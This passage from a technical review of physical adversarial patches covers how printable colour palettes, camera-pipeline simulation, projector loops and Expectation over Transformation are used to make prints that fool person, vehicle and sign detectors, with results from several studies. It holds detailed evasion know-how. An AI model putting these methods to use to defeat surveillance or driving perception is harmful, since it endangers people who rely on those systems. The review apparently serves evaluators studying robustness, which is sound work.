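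TV is an imprecise way to do this because its formula includes neither the viewing distance nor the printer's resolution. Halving the contrast of the stripes halves the penalty, as does doubling their width, so a large TV weight can produce a faded patch instead of a coarse one. The low-pass filter described earlier removes only detail that is too fine and leaves broad areas of strong contrast almost unchanged.

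A plain TV penalty also blurs the outlines of any design that the patch should resemble. Shrestha and colleagues, whose decals imitate cargo markings, reduce the penalty at the edges of the reference design by multiplying it by exp(−|∇a|/0.10), where |∇a| is the size of the colour change in the design. At a change of 0.3, only 5% of the penalty remains. *TRAP* uses TV and also tries to make the patch smoother by optimising the weights of a small network that generates it. Such networks tend to produce coherent shapes before fine noise.

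It is hard to isolate how much smoothing weakens a patch. Bagley and colleagues found that TV made a negligible difference in digital tests, but their patches were already built from flat areas of colour, so TV had little left to smooth. Shrestha and colleagues measured the combined effect of several constraints. In simulated images, a 2 m patch with unrestricted pixels defeated the segmentation model SegFormer-B0 in 26.5% of trials. A patch limited in fine detail, smoothness, colour and design did so in 12.7%, and a plain grey square in 8.2%. The constraints thus removed about three quarters of the advantage over the square. A digital test includes this loss but not any gain from the patch surviving printing better.

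### Patches built from clusters

Bagley and colleagues make coarseness part of the patch's construction. They use an algorithm called SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering), which divides an image into small regions of similar colour, known as superpixels. SLIC gives each pixel five coordinates, three for colour and two for position, and measures its distance from the centre of each cluster as

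$$D = \sqrt{\omega D_s^2 + D_c^2}$$

Here D_s is the distance in position, D_c is the distance in colour, and ω sets how much position counts. The algorithm assigns pixels to nearby centres, moves each centre to the average of its pixels and repeats. It then gives every pixel its cluster's average colour, which turns the patch into irregular regions of uniform colour.

Earlier researchers fixed the tiles before optimisation. Bagley and colleagues recompute them at every step, so the boundaries can move as the colours change. To pass gradients through this operation, they assume that a tiny change in colour moves no pixel to another cluster. They derive the gradient with the implicit function theorem, though under that assumption differentiating the average directly gives the same result. If a tile has 25 pixels, raising one of them by 0.1 raises the whole tile by 0.004. When gradients are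 passed back, each pixel receives the average of the gradients across its tile. If the attack would benefit from lightening half the pixels and darkening the other half equally, the average is zero and the tile doesn't change. Detail finer than a tile therefore can't improve the attack.

They varied the number of tiles from 500 to 4,000. Patches with fewer than about 1,000 tiles were weak, and using more than that brought no further gain. In a digital test against YOLOv2, the detector used to compute the patches, two clustered patches reduced AP to 22.23 and 16.28, compared with 24.97 for the 2019 method. Clustering only after optimisation gave an AP of 30.64. A patch of random pixels left AP at 92.23.

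The benefit of clustering is less certain than it appears from those numbers. The two clustered patches differ only in their number of tiles (4,000 and 3,600), which should hardly matter in that range, yet their AP scores are 6 points apart. The weaker one beats the 2019 method by less than 3 points. Results on other detectors were mixed. The better clustered patch reduced AP to 62.36 on YOLOv5m, compared with 74.14 for the 2019 method, but on YOLOv5s the 2019 method reduced AP further, to 33.25 compared with 37.73.

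For their physical tests, Bagley and colleagues displayed the patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard figures so they could swap patches without changing the pose, position or lighting. At most distances from 2 to 9 m, the clustered patches lowered the detector's score more than the 2019 patch did, though all the curves were erratic. These results support the idea that tiles survive distance and photography, but because the tests used a screen, whether tiles also print better remains untested.

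### One printer's gamut, measured

In September 2026, Shrestha and colleagues replaced the generic colour list with measurements of what their own printer produced. They printed a chart of 216 colours using the printer and material intended for the decal, then scanned it. They straightened the scan with a homography computed from four square markers in the corners and read off the printed colour of each square in the chart.

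They expressed the results in CIELAB, a colour space designed around human vision. Its coordinates are lightness L\*, a green-to-red value a\* and a blue-to-yellow value b\*. Chroma, the distance from grey, is

$$C^* = \sqrt{(a^*)^2 + (b^*)^2}$$

CIEDE2000 is a formula for the difference between two CIELAB colours, corrected so that equal values match about equal differences in how the colours look. The smallest difference people notice between two colours side by side is about 1.

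The median CIEDE2000 difference between the requested and printed colours was 14.4, and one square in twenty was off by more than about 24.9. Mean chroma fell from 60.1 to 32.7, a loss of 46%. These figures describe one printer and one material, and they include any scanner colour error. CIEDE2000 reflects human colour perception, so a difference of 14.4 does not translate directly into an effect on a vision model. With errors this large, a patch can satisfy a generic colour list and still look quite different once printed.

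The program then used the measured colours as a constraint. It reduced them to eight representative colours, added those of the reference design, and snapped every area of the patch to a permitted colour at each step. The NPS only penalises unprintable colours, whereas this constraint rules them out. The median distance from the patch's colours to the nearest printable colour was 8.0 with the generic palette and zero with the measured one.

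### Does a printable palette weaken the attack?

Shrestha and colleagues optimised patches that shared all seventeen recorded settings and differed only in the permitted colours. One palette came from an evenly spaced RGB cube and the other from the measured gamut. They ran each optimisation from three random starts, using SegFormer-B0 and the detector RetinaNet, and scored the results on 2,534 simulated views of three vehicles. The control was the unoptimised reference design. The table gives average success rates, and the last column shows which palette did better only where all three of its runs beat all three of the other's by a usable margin.

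| Target model | Generic palette | Measured gamut | Control | Effect of measured gamut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 (segmentation) | 65.5% | 77.5% | 17.3% | Stronger |
| SegFormer-B0 (segmentation) | 10.6% | 14.7% | 0.1% | Stronger |
| SegFormer-B2 (segmentation) | 1.2% | 1.7% | 0.0% | Stronger |
| FCN-R50 (segmentation) | 18.7% | 21.3% | 1.2% | Unresolved |
| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T (segmentation) | 5.0% | 6.0% | 1.0% | Unresolved |
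| UPerNet-Swin-T (segmentation) | 3.7% | 3.5% | 0.3% | Unresolved |
| CLIPSeg, prompt "a car" | 55.3% | 43.4% | 32.6% | Weaker |
| CLIPSeg, prompt "a parked car" | 53.6% | 41.4% | 37.0% | Weaker |
| YOLOv8n (detection) | 6.2% | 4.4% | 3.7% | Weaker |
| FCOS (detection) | 6.6% | 5.6% | 4.9% | Weaker |
| Faster R-CNN (detection) | 3.4% | 2.7% | 1.1% | Unresolved |
| RetinaNet (detection) | 5.4% | 5.1% | 3.4% | Unresolved |

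The measured gamut helped on three of the six segmentation models with a fixed list of classes. It hurt on two of the four detectors and on CLIPSeg, which segments objects specified in a text prompt. Some of these differences deserve little weight. If two palettes were equally good, all three runs with one would still beat all three runs with the other 10% of the time, so about one of the twelve rows could show such a split by luck. The gap on SegFormer-B2 is only half a percentage point. DeepLabv3-R101 shows a large gain, but it found only 27% of the vehicles before any attack. The shifts of about 12 points in opposite directions on DeepLabv3-R101 and CLIPSeg are much harder to dismiss.

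This comparison was digital, so no printer degraded the generic patch. It measures how much effectiveness an attacker loses by using only printable colours, which on some models was none. It does not measure how much those colours help on paper, and neither does the later physical test, which used only the measured-gamut decal.

A plausible explanation for the gains was that a smaller, duller palette keeps the optimiser away from fragile patterns. Shrestha and colleagues tested it with eleven more patches on SegFormer-B0, changing one property of the palette at a time:

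| Property varied | Values | Success rate, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Mean chroma, with eight colours | 16.4, 32.8 (measured), 47.7, 58.6 | 10.3%, 15.1%, 14.6%, 14.2% |
| Number of colours, with similar chroma | 3, 5, 8 (measured), 16, 32 | 11.0%, 11.9%, 15.1%, 10.7%, 12.6% |
| Hues, with eight colours and similar lightness and chroma | Three random sets | 3.5%, 11.3%, 13.6% |

The explanation failed because palettes about as saturated as the generic one, or more so, did nearly as well as the measured one, and only the dullest palette was clearly worse. Performance showed no trend with the number of colours. Changing the hues had the largest effect, with a fourfold difference between the best and worst random sets. Because each palette had only one run, Shrestha and colleagues treat gaps below about 4 points as unresolved. They do not know why certain hues suit certain models, so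 an evaluator can't yet assume that a printability constraint makes a patch weaker or stronger and has to test its effect on the model in question.

### Calibrating with a printed chart

A palette limits the attacker to colours that print as requested. Colour calibration is less restrictive, because a colour that prints wrongly is still usable if the error is predictable. The procedure has five steps:

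1. The attacker prints a chart of known colours with the printer, paper and settings intended for the patch.
2. The target camera photographs the chart under the expected light. Averaging the pixels inside each square removes most of the sensor noise and gives one observed colour for each requested colour.
3. The attacker fits a function f that predicts the observed colour q from the requested colour p.
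4. During optimisation, the program applies f to every texel before warping the patch into the scene. The function stays fixed while the patch changes.
5. The attacker prints the original patch file. Printing the converted version would apply the colour change twice, once in software and once in the printer and camera.

*TRAP* fits f with a multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network. Ye and colleagues use a third-order polynomial, fitted to a chart photographed by the robot's own camera. A full third-order polynomial in red, green and blue has 20 terms for each output channel, including products such as red times green squared. These mixed terms matter because the red in the photograph depends on all the inks, not only on the red value in the file. A neural network can fit more irregular changes, but with few chart squares it can also fit their measurement errors. A polynomial is smoother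 but less reliable for colours beyond those on the chart.

The gradient passes through f by the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p} = J_f(p)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial q}$$

J_f is a 3 by 3 matrix that records how much each observed channel changes with each requested one. If a vivid blue and a slightly less vivid blue both lie outside the gamut and print almost alike, f is nearly flat between them. The corresponding entries of J_f are then close to zero, so the optimiser receives almost no gradient towards the more vivid blue. Calibration cannot recover the missing blue, but it lets the digital test show the blue that the camera will record.

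The chart's squares are large and uniform, so f captures average colours but not how ink spreads between texels. TV, clustering or a low-pass filter is still needed to handle fine detail. The robot trials in both papers combined calibration with a homography and random variation, so their success rates do not show how much calibration contributed.

A mapping also belongs to the conditions in which someone measured it. *TRAP* accordingly describes its colour model as specific to the deployment. The value that a camera records in channel k is approximately

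$$q_k = g\!\left(\int E(\lambda)\,R(\lambda)\,S_k(\lambda)\,d\lambda\right)$$

where E is the strength of the light at each wavelength λ, R is the share that the print reflects, S_k is the sensor's sensitivity, and g stands for the camera's later processing. Of these, only R belongs to the print. A warmer lamp changes E, and a different camera changes S_k and g.

Rescaling the colours corrects a change in brightness well and a change in tint roughly. It cannot correct every change of lamp, because two ink mixtures with different reflectance curves may look identical under one light and different under another. The original f then predicts the same colour for both mixtures, although they differ in the new photograph. Gloss adds an error that depends on the camera's position, because a chart photographed from one position does not show glare that is visible only from another.

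The mapping g may change even with the same phone and lamp, because automatic exposure and white balance respond to the whole scene. A white tablecloth beside the patch can be enough to change it. The random brightness changes in Ye and colleagues' optimisation cover some of this drift, but they leave the balance between red, green and blue roughly the same, so they do not prepare the patch for a lamp of another colour. That would require photographing charts under several lights or randomly changing each channel separately.

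## What does a phone camera do to the image before a model sees it?

A phone turns light into a picture in about ten steps. Most of these steps run in software that the phone's maker tuned to produce pictures people like. A photographed colour chart shows how the steps together change large, uniform squares, but a patch also contains fine detail, which they can blur, exaggerate or turn into patterns that are not on the paper.

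The 20 cm print from the worked example, seen face on from 2 m, helps show which steps matter. Each pixel of the model's input spans 6.25 photograph pixels.

### Lens, shutter and exposure

A lens brings only one distance into exact focus. A point at any other distance spreads into a disc whose width, in photograph pixels, is about

$$b = A\,f\,\left|\frac{1}{S} - \frac{1}{D}\right|$$

where A is the width of the lens opening in metres, f is the focal length in pixels, S is the distance in focus and D is the distance to the print. If a phone with a 3 mm opening focuses on something 50 cm away, it spreads each point of the print over 13 pixels, or 2 pixels of the model's input. If it focuses at 1 m, the disc is 4 pixels wide and shrinking hides most of the blur. Fine stripes of two saturated colours merge into a duller mixture. A program can imitate this with a differentiable blur of the same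 width.

Motion blur depends on the exposure time. If the user's hand turns the phone at 10 degrees a second, the picture shifts by 17 pixels during a 1/30-second exposure but by only 1 pixel during a 1/500-second exposure. The blur smears together stripes that run across the movement, but stripes that run along it stay visible. Averaging shifted copies of the picture imitates this blur. The program has to vary the blur's direction and length because the attacker doesn't know how the phone will move.

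Too much light causes clipping, in which a sensor reading reaches its maximum and stops rising. Suppose a vivid red on the print should give readings of 0.6 for red, 0.2 for green and 0.1 for blue, with 1 as the maximum. At four times the exposure, green and blue rise to 0.8 and 0.4, but red stops at 1, so the photograph shows a pale orange. Clipping is easy to simulate, but the gradient is zero wherever a reading has clipped, so the optimiser gets no signal from those readings.

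### From sensor readings to a picture

Most cameras cover each sensor pixel with a red, green or blue filter. In the usual layout, half the pixels record green, a quarter red and a quarter blue. **Demosaicing** fills in the two missing colours at each pixel from its neighbours. The red readings lie two pixels apart, so they can record only red patterns that repeat every four pixels or more. If the print has red and black stripes one texel wide that repeat every 2.3 pixels, the red readings turn them into false bands that repeat about every 17. Lens blur would make the bands faint, but unlike the real stripes, they are coarse enough to reach the model's input. Simple demosaicing averages neighbours, so gradients pass through it, but phone makers use more elaborate methods, often unpublished, that an attacker can only approximate.

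**White balance** multiplies the three colour channels by separate factors so that white paper looks white under any lamp. One simple rule chooses factors that make the scene's average colour grey. With this rule, a vivid red patch that fills a tenth of a grey scene would reduce the red in the whole picture by about 18%. The print at 2 m fills only 0.7% of the frame and would reduce it by about 1%. A program can apply any three factors, but the right ones depend on the rest of the scene.

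**Noise reduction** smooths small variations and keeps strong edges. It cannot reliably distinguish sensor grain from faint printed texture, so it removes some of both, especially in dim light. It often smooths colour more than brightness, so red and green stripes of equal brightness can fade while black and white ones stay visible. A blur can simulate this crudely, but a neural network trained on a camera's inputs and outputs can do so more accurately.

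Many phones also **merge several frames** taken in quick succession. Averaging nine frames cuts random noise to a third, which preserves the pattern, but imperfect alignment softens the pattern. Averaging slightly shifted copies of an image simulates this merging and is differentiable, but it leaves out each phone's rules for choosing, aligning and rejecting frames.

**Tone mapping** fits the sensor's wide range of brightness into an ordinary picture file. When a phone applies one brightness curve to the whole picture, the effect is easy to simulate. Many phones also adjust dark and bright areas separately, so the same red can look different beside a window than beside a wall. Simulating that requires processing the whole scene along with the patch.

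**Sharpening** exaggerates the differences between neighbouring pixels. *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) simulates it with a filter that multiplies each pixel by five and subtracts its four nearest neighbours, followed by an adjustable blur. At an edge between greys of 0.3 and 0.7, the filter alone gives −0.1 on the dark side and 1.1 on the bright side, which clip to 0 (black) and 1 (white). Gradients pass through the filter, except at clipped pixels.

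### Compression and resizing

JPEG compression divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine waves, and rounds the fine waves most heavily. It also usually stores colour at lower resolution than brightness, so both steps degrade fine, saturated detail. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so attackers replace it with a smooth approximation. In the full photograph, a block is about 1.3 pixels wide at the model's input resolution, so most of the damage is too fine to matter. If an app shrinks the picture before compressing it, the whole print is fewer than six blocks wide, and compression removes detail the model could have used.

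How much the earlier steps matter depends on resizing, which the simulation can copy from the target's software. In this example, resizing averages out most sharpening halos and demosaicing errors, but changes in exposure and colour remain because they cover large areas. A system that crops the photograph around the patch before resizing keeps more of the fine errors.

### Counting changed pixels

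In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) compared three patch files with photographs of their prints, using three cameras and an industrial printer priced at about $35,000. As a baseline, they also photographed an unchanged indoor scene four times with each camera, 30 seconds apart, and compared consecutive shots. The table gives averages for each camera, with the largest change measured on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

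| Camera | Pixels changed, file to print | Largest change, file to print | Pixels changed, repeated shots | Largest change, repeated shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 | 99.2% | 212 | 73.6% | 49 |
| ZED2i stereo camera | 99.4% | 214 | 89.5% | 72 |
| YI dashboard camera | 99.4% | 237 | 71.7% | 103 |
| Average | 99.34% | 221 | 78.26% | 75 |

The first column does not show that the attack stops working, because a count of changed pixels treats a shift of one brightness level the same as a change from black to white. Random noise with a standard deviation of one level would alter nearly three quarters of the values in a colour channel between two shots, but a person would see no difference. When Kurakin and colleagues printed and photographed adversarial images made with a single-step attack, the images kept almost all their effect, even though nearly every pixel must have changed.

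The largest change is not much more informative, because one misaligned pixel at an edge can produce it. Biton and colleagues attribute the 99.34% to printing, but lighting, the camera and any misalignment also contributed to it.

Detector scores are better evidence. In a separate test, the team made patches for five objects using the default settings of two existing attacks, one against the detector YOLOv3 and the other against Faster R-CNN. The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with the patch pasted into the file and 0.90 with the patch printed. The printed patches therefore lowered confidence by only about a quarter as much as the digital ones. The patches had no colour calibration, so this result applies to uncorrected prints.

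### A projector and a camera in the loop

As a remedy, Biton and colleagues propose PAPLA (Physical-domain Adversarial Patch Learning Augmentation). A projector shines the current patch onto the object, a camera photographs the scene, and the program updates the patch from that photograph and projects it again. The loop includes the real lens, lighting and ISP, so nobody has to model them. It doesn't need a printer, because the finished patch is also projected.

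The loop does not provide the derivative of these physical steps, but a gradient-based attack can still work if the program calculates how the photographed pixels should change and applies the same changes to the projected pixels. This assumes that making a projected colour brighter also makes it brighter in the photograph.

The laboratory tests used a stereo camera, which has two lenses side by side. The table gives YOLOv3's confidence score for one lens, then the higher of its scores for the two lenses. Lower values mean a stronger attack.

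| Object | Printed, one lens | Projected, one lens | Printed, higher of two | Projected, higher of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Model car | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| Potted plant | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Cup | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.53 |

Projection beat printing in every row, but its advantage shrank when a second lens could also detect the object, which suggests the patch partly fitted one lens's view. With a different attack on a potted plant, Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and SSD scored 0.96, 0.71 and 0.70 when the attack was printed, and 0.56, 0.48 and 0.41 when it was projected.

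Another 81 runs on the model car combined three projectors, three light levels, three distances and three angles. The median fall in confidence was 0.65% at 0.5 m, 15.91% at 1 m and 76.53% at 1.5 m. Beyond 1.5 m, the detector missed the car even without a patch, so the strongest results came at the limit of its detection range. The median fall was 29.60% with the brightest projector and 6.74% with the weakest, but this difference was not statistically significant.

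Surface colour also mattered. Confidence fell by 100% on white, light grey and yellow cups, but by only 45% on a blue one. A projector can only add light to a surface, which limits the colours it can produce.

Outdoors, YOLOv4's confidence score for a real parked car fell from 0.95 to zero, and its score for a stop sign fell from 0.95 to 0.39. The scores fluctuated during optimisation.

The main comparison includes unpatched objects, pasted patches, prints and projections, but not an unoptimised projection of equal brightness, so some of PAPLA's advantage may come from shining a strong light on the object. PAPLA also needs a stationary object with a suitable surface and a clear line of sight from the projector. It shows that optimising through real equipment can work, but it does not produce a better print.

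### Real lamps and software colour changes

For simulation to replace the real camera, changes made in software should affect a patch the way real changes do. Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) tested this in *Breaking the Illusion* on a fixed indoor scene with a bottle, a cup, a plant and other objects. Their main patch, a "global" one, sits beside the objects and suppresses YOLOv3's detections across the scene. They used webcams, not phones, and changed the lighting with a colour-adjustable lamp.

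| Property changed | Effect on the printed patch | Effect of the software change on the pasted patch |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Larger patches work better | Same trend, stronger attack |
| Tilt about the horizontal or vertical axis | Works up to about 40 degrees | Same range, stronger attack |
| Rotation within the picture | Fails beyond about 20 degrees | Same limit, stronger attack |
| Brightness | Fails once the image clips | No clear effect |
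| Hue | Fails at lamp hues of 200 to 300 degrees | Slightly weaker at 150 to 200 degrees |

Simulated and real results agreed well for geometric changes but not for lighting changes. In one example, AP averaged over the object classes was 0.40 under a coloured lamp and 0.14 when software imitated that lamp, so the attack looked much stronger in simulation. To choose the software settings, Schack and colleagues trained a small neural network to match brightness, contrast, hue and saturation. The network had only 23 training images and matched the lamp poorly, which may explain some of the gap.

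There is also a physical reason to expect a gap. Hue is an angle on the colour circle, with red at 0, green at 120 and blue at 240 degrees. Suppose a patch has red stripes that reflect (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) of the red, green and blue light, and yellow stripes that reflect (0.8, 0.8, 0.1). Under a blue lamp with strengths (0.1, 0.1, 1), they become (0.08, 0.01, 0.1) and (0.08, 0.08, 0.1), which differ by only 0.07. Rotating the hue by 120 degrees in software turns the stripes green and cyan but keeps their original difference of 0.7. Multiplying each colour channel by its own factor would imitate the lamp much better. Schack and colleagues suggest another cause, that the detector's training images included few red and violet scenes.

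The brightness test used a fixed exposure time so that strong light would overexpose the picture. Automatic exposure would prevent some of this, so the test does not show how often phone pictures are overexposed.

They also tested "local" patches, which partly cover the object, against YOLOv5. A patch 4 cm wide left confidence in the bottle at 0.55, while a 7 cm patch reduced it to 0.003. The tennis racket needed an 11 cm patch. Brightness had no consistent effect on these patches. As the light rose from 6 to 61 lux, confidence in the patched picture of a person fell from 0.54 to 0.01, but confidence in the patched racket rose from 0 to 0.71.

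### Patches for unknown cameras

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) put a simulated image signal processor (ISP) into the optimisation loop. Ordinary ISP software provides no gradient, so they trained a neural network on 2,270 pairs of images to copy an open-source ISP simulator. Six adjustable numbers control the network's colour correction, tone correction and noise reduction. The network does not model exposure time, aperture or sensor sensitivity.

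The program alternates between changing the patch to hide people from YOLOv5 and, with the patch held fixed, changing the six numbers to make people detectable again. The patch therefore has to work under the least favourable ISP settings the program can find. The simulated ISP processes only the patch, which the program then pastes into a finished photograph, so the simulation cannot reproduce adjustments that depend on the whole scene.

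Wei and colleagues printed six patches and photographed a person carrying each one. They took 20 pictures per patch with each camera, spread over four sessions. One patch was unoptimised random noise and never hid the person. The table gives the ASR for the other five. Two were made with earlier methods, the 2019 method for hiding people and T-SEA from 2023. The last three were made with the new method, one without the simulated ISP, one with random ISP settings, and one with the full method.

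| Camera | 2019 method | T-SEA | No simulated ISP | Random settings | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony α7R4 | 20% | 0% | 55% | 75% | 95% |
| Canon DS126231 | 35% | 0% | 70% | 65% | 95% |
| iPhone 15 | 0% | 5% | 60% | 70% | 100% |
| Redmi K20 | 10% | 0% | 75% | 70% | 90% |
| Huawei P50 | 20% | 0% | 85% | 80% | 100% |
| Samsung S22 | 20% | 0% | 75% | 50% | 95% |
| Average | 17.5% | 0.8% | 70.0% | 68.3% | 95.8% |

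Each picture changes the success rate by 5 percentage points, so the full method's results do not show that any of the six cameras is more vulnerable than another. The method's lead over the other patches is much larger. Using random ISP settings did not improve average success over leaving the ISP out, and success varied just as much between cameras. Success improved only when the program searched for unfavourable settings. The test covered only one printed patch per method, so some of the difference between methods could come from variation between optimisation runs.

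In digital tests, Wei and colleagues tried nine patterns under four simulated ISP settings, and success was higher than without the added processing in 35 of the 36 comparisons. These results do not support what they argue, that ISP processing inherently weakens attacks. Even the success rate for random noise rose from 7.3% to as much as 14.9%, which suggests that the processing itself made some people harder to detect.

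JPEG compression did little to protect the detector. It lowered the full method's physical success rate from 95.8% to 93.3% and raised the rate for the version without an ISP from 70.0% to 90.8%. Retraining the detector on the full method's patches reduced their physical success rate to zero, though an attacker who could compute a new patch against the retrained detector might do better.

### Fitting the simulation to photographs

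To fit their camera model, Cheng and colleagues printed 45 training images and photographed them from 4 to 40 m over five days. The model adds haze, then one blur for the camera's optical filter and another for the area of each sensor pixel, and finally eight filters, including exposure, contrast, saturation, sharpening and colour temperature. The program adjusts these steps until the converted image files match the photographs as closely as possible.

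The model blurs the image before shrinking it, which avoids the aliasing described earlier.

Against YOLOv5, the average physical attack success rate over seven distances was 22% without the fitted model of haze and camera effects and 65% with it. Because the model covers both, the 43-point gain can't be attributed to the camera steps alone. Adding a technique that combines near and far views raised the rate to 74%, compared with 5% for a random pattern. The 74% was measured with a Xiaomi Civi phone, and the same patch scored 68% on a Huawei Nova 11 SE and 72% on an OPPO A9.

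In these experiments, adding more random variation helped less than fitting a model of the camera or searching for the camera's least favourable settings. When Cheng and colleagues used ordinary EOT with color and noise changes at one, three and ten times the original strength, success averaged 22%, 10% and 8%. Woo and Lee similarly found that adding simulated weather did not necessarily improve patches for aerial images.

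### Several frames in one photograph

The effect of multi-frame photography on patches remains unclear. Wei et al. and Cheng et al. tested seven phones between them, any of which may have merged several frames into one photo. Their success rates reflect whatever processing the phones applied, so the effect of merging can't be separated from that of noise reduction, tone mapping or sharpening. Neither simulation combines several exposures.

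Merging frames could help an attack by reducing noise and clipping, which would preserve the pattern, or hinder it by blurring the pattern if the frames are poorly aligned. If the phone or the person carrying the patch moves, the software may use many frames for the background and fewer for the patch. In the repeated shots by Biton and colleagues, the iPhone 16 showed the smallest maximum changes. Merging would tend to produce this result, but so could a better sensor or stronger noise reduction.

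Results from still photographs may not apply to live video, because a phone has less time to process each video frame and may combine frames differently or not at all.

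## How is a patch optimised for many views at once?

An attacker who can simulate a homography, a printer and a camera may still not know how the patch will be viewed or lit. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) therefore optimises the patch's average result over many simulated photographs with different views, lighting and noise.

### The objective

For a patch p, the objective is

$$\hat{p} = \arg\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\; t \sim T}\Big[L\big(F(A(p, x, t)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

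Here x is a scene drawn from a collection of images X, and t is one complete set of conditions (a camera pose, a light level and a noise pattern) drawn from a distribution T that the attacker chooses. The function A produces the simulated photograph, F is the model under attack, y is the output the attacker wants, and L is the loss. The symbol 𝔼 means the average over all scenes and conditions, weighted by how often each occurs, and arg min selects the patch with the lowest average loss. Brown and colleagues' formula for the universal patch is a special case in which only the image, location, size and rotation vary.

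T contains endless combinations, so no program can compute the average exactly. It estimates the gradient from N random draws instead:

$$\nabla_p\,\mathbb{E}[L] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_p\, L\big(F(A(p, x_i, t_i)),\, y\big)$$

This works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. The estimate's random error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent draws, so 40 draws give about one sixth the error of one.

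### One step of the optimisation

The following steps trace one texel whose current value is 0.50 on a scale of 0 to 1.

1. The program draws a scene image, a camera pose, a brightness factor and a noise pattern. Suppose the brightness factor is 1.2.
2. It applies the colour mapping fitted to the printed chart, and the texel becomes 0.46.
3. It multiplies the patch by the brightness factor, which brings the texel to 0.55, then warps the patch with the homography for that pose and pastes it into the scene.
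4. It adds the noise to the finished picture. Where the texel lands, the noise is −0.02, so the model receives about 0.53.
5. It runs the model, computes the loss and passes the gradient back through the same operations. Suppose the loss falls by 0.10 for each unit of extra brightness at that pixel. If the colour mapping has a slope of 0.8 there, the texel's gradient is −0.10 × 1.2 × 0.8 = −0.096.
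6. It repeats this for the other draws and averages the gradients. If three more draws give −0.050, +0.080 and −0.014, the average is −0.020.
7. It moves the texel a small step against the average gradient, say from 0.50 to 0.51, and clips any value that has left the range from 0 to 1.

The third draw would have darkened the texel, but the other three outweighed it. The next step starts from the new patch and usually uses new draws.

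### Two patches and two views

Suppose patch A succeeds 95% of the time when seen face on and 20% of the time when seen at 60 degrees, while patch B succeeds 75% and 70% of the time. An attacker who optimises only for the face-on view would choose A. If the two views are equally common, A succeeds 57.5% of the time on average and B 72.5%, so an attacker using EOT would choose B.

The result depends on how often each view occurs and on the form of the loss. A has the higher average if more than five sevenths of the views (71%) are face on. If the four numbers are the probabilities that a classifier gives the target class, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, A has the lower average loss only when more than 84% of the views are face on, because the logarithm penalises the 0.20 heavily.

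A patch can have a good average and still perform poorly in one view. A third patch with probabilities of 1.00 and 0.50 would have a higher average than B, at 75%, but would be worse than B at 60 degrees. An attacker who needs the patch to work in every view can instead optimise for the least favourable conditions, as Wei and colleagues did with their simulated camera settings.

### Where the method came from

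Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced EOT. They altered whole images and whole object surfaces, and they wanted the changes to be hard to see, so their objective has a second term:

$$\arg\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x')) - \lambda\,\big\|\mathrm{LAB}(t(x')) - \mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\big\|_2\Big]$$

The first part rewards a high probability for the target class $y_t$. The second penalises the colour difference, measured in CIELAB space, between the altered image x′ and the original x after both have gone through the same transformation. A larger λ makes the change less visible but weakens the attack. Patch attacks usually drop the second part because the patch need not be hidden.

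Their two-dimensional test used 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a random target class, against the classifier Inception v3. They scored each altered image under 1,000 random combinations of size, rotation, position, brightness and noise, all produced in software. On average, the classifier chose the target class 96.4% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the original images. The paper gives no success rate for photographs of flat paper prints, so it is not evidence that EOT works on paper.

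For three-dimensional objects, they treated rendering as the transformation and passed gradients back through it to the surface. They made 200 textures, one for each of 20 target classes on each of ten digital objects, and rendered each in 100 random poses. Average success was 83.4%, but it varied much more than in the flat test, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points instead of 4.4.

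They then had two objects made on a colour 3D printer. Its colour errors varied from print to print, which a fixed colour mapping could not correct, so they sampled the errors instead. At each draw, the program multiplied each colour channel by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3, shifted it by up to 0.15, and varied the overall brightness from half to double. They photographed each object 100 times while walking around it and moving the camera up and down.

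| Object and target class | Classified as the target | Another wrong class | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, as a rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, as an espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time, so the surface pattern caused the errors. These photographs were the first strong evidence that sampled transformations can prepare a pattern for real ones. They cover two objects, from viewpoints chosen by hand. Athalye and colleagues do not report simulated success rates for these two textures, so nobody can calculate how much the success rate fell between rendering and photograph. They also did not repeat the test without EOT.

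### The combined loss for detectors

Most patches for object detectors combine EOT with penalties on colour and fine detail. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, set the pattern with a patch about 40 cm square that a person holds in front of the body. Their loss is

$$L = L_{obj} + \alpha L_{NPS} + \beta L_{TV}$$

where $L_{obj}$ is the highest objectness score in the image, $L_{NPS}$ is the non-printability score and $L_{TV}$ is total variation. In a photograph of several people, the gradient comes only from the box with the highest score. Once that score falls below another, later steps work on the other box.

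The weights α and β set how much the penalties count relative to the detection score. Suppose a change of colour lowers the highest objectness from 0.60 to 0.52 and raises the NPS by 5. With α at 0.01, the penalty grows by 0.05, which is less than the 0.08 drop in objectness, so the optimiser makes the change. With α at 0.02, the penalty grows by 0.10 and the optimiser keeps the original colour. A large α therefore restricts the patch to a few printable colours, and a large β can fade the pattern. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) counters the fading by adding a term that keeps the variation in the patch's colours above a minimum.

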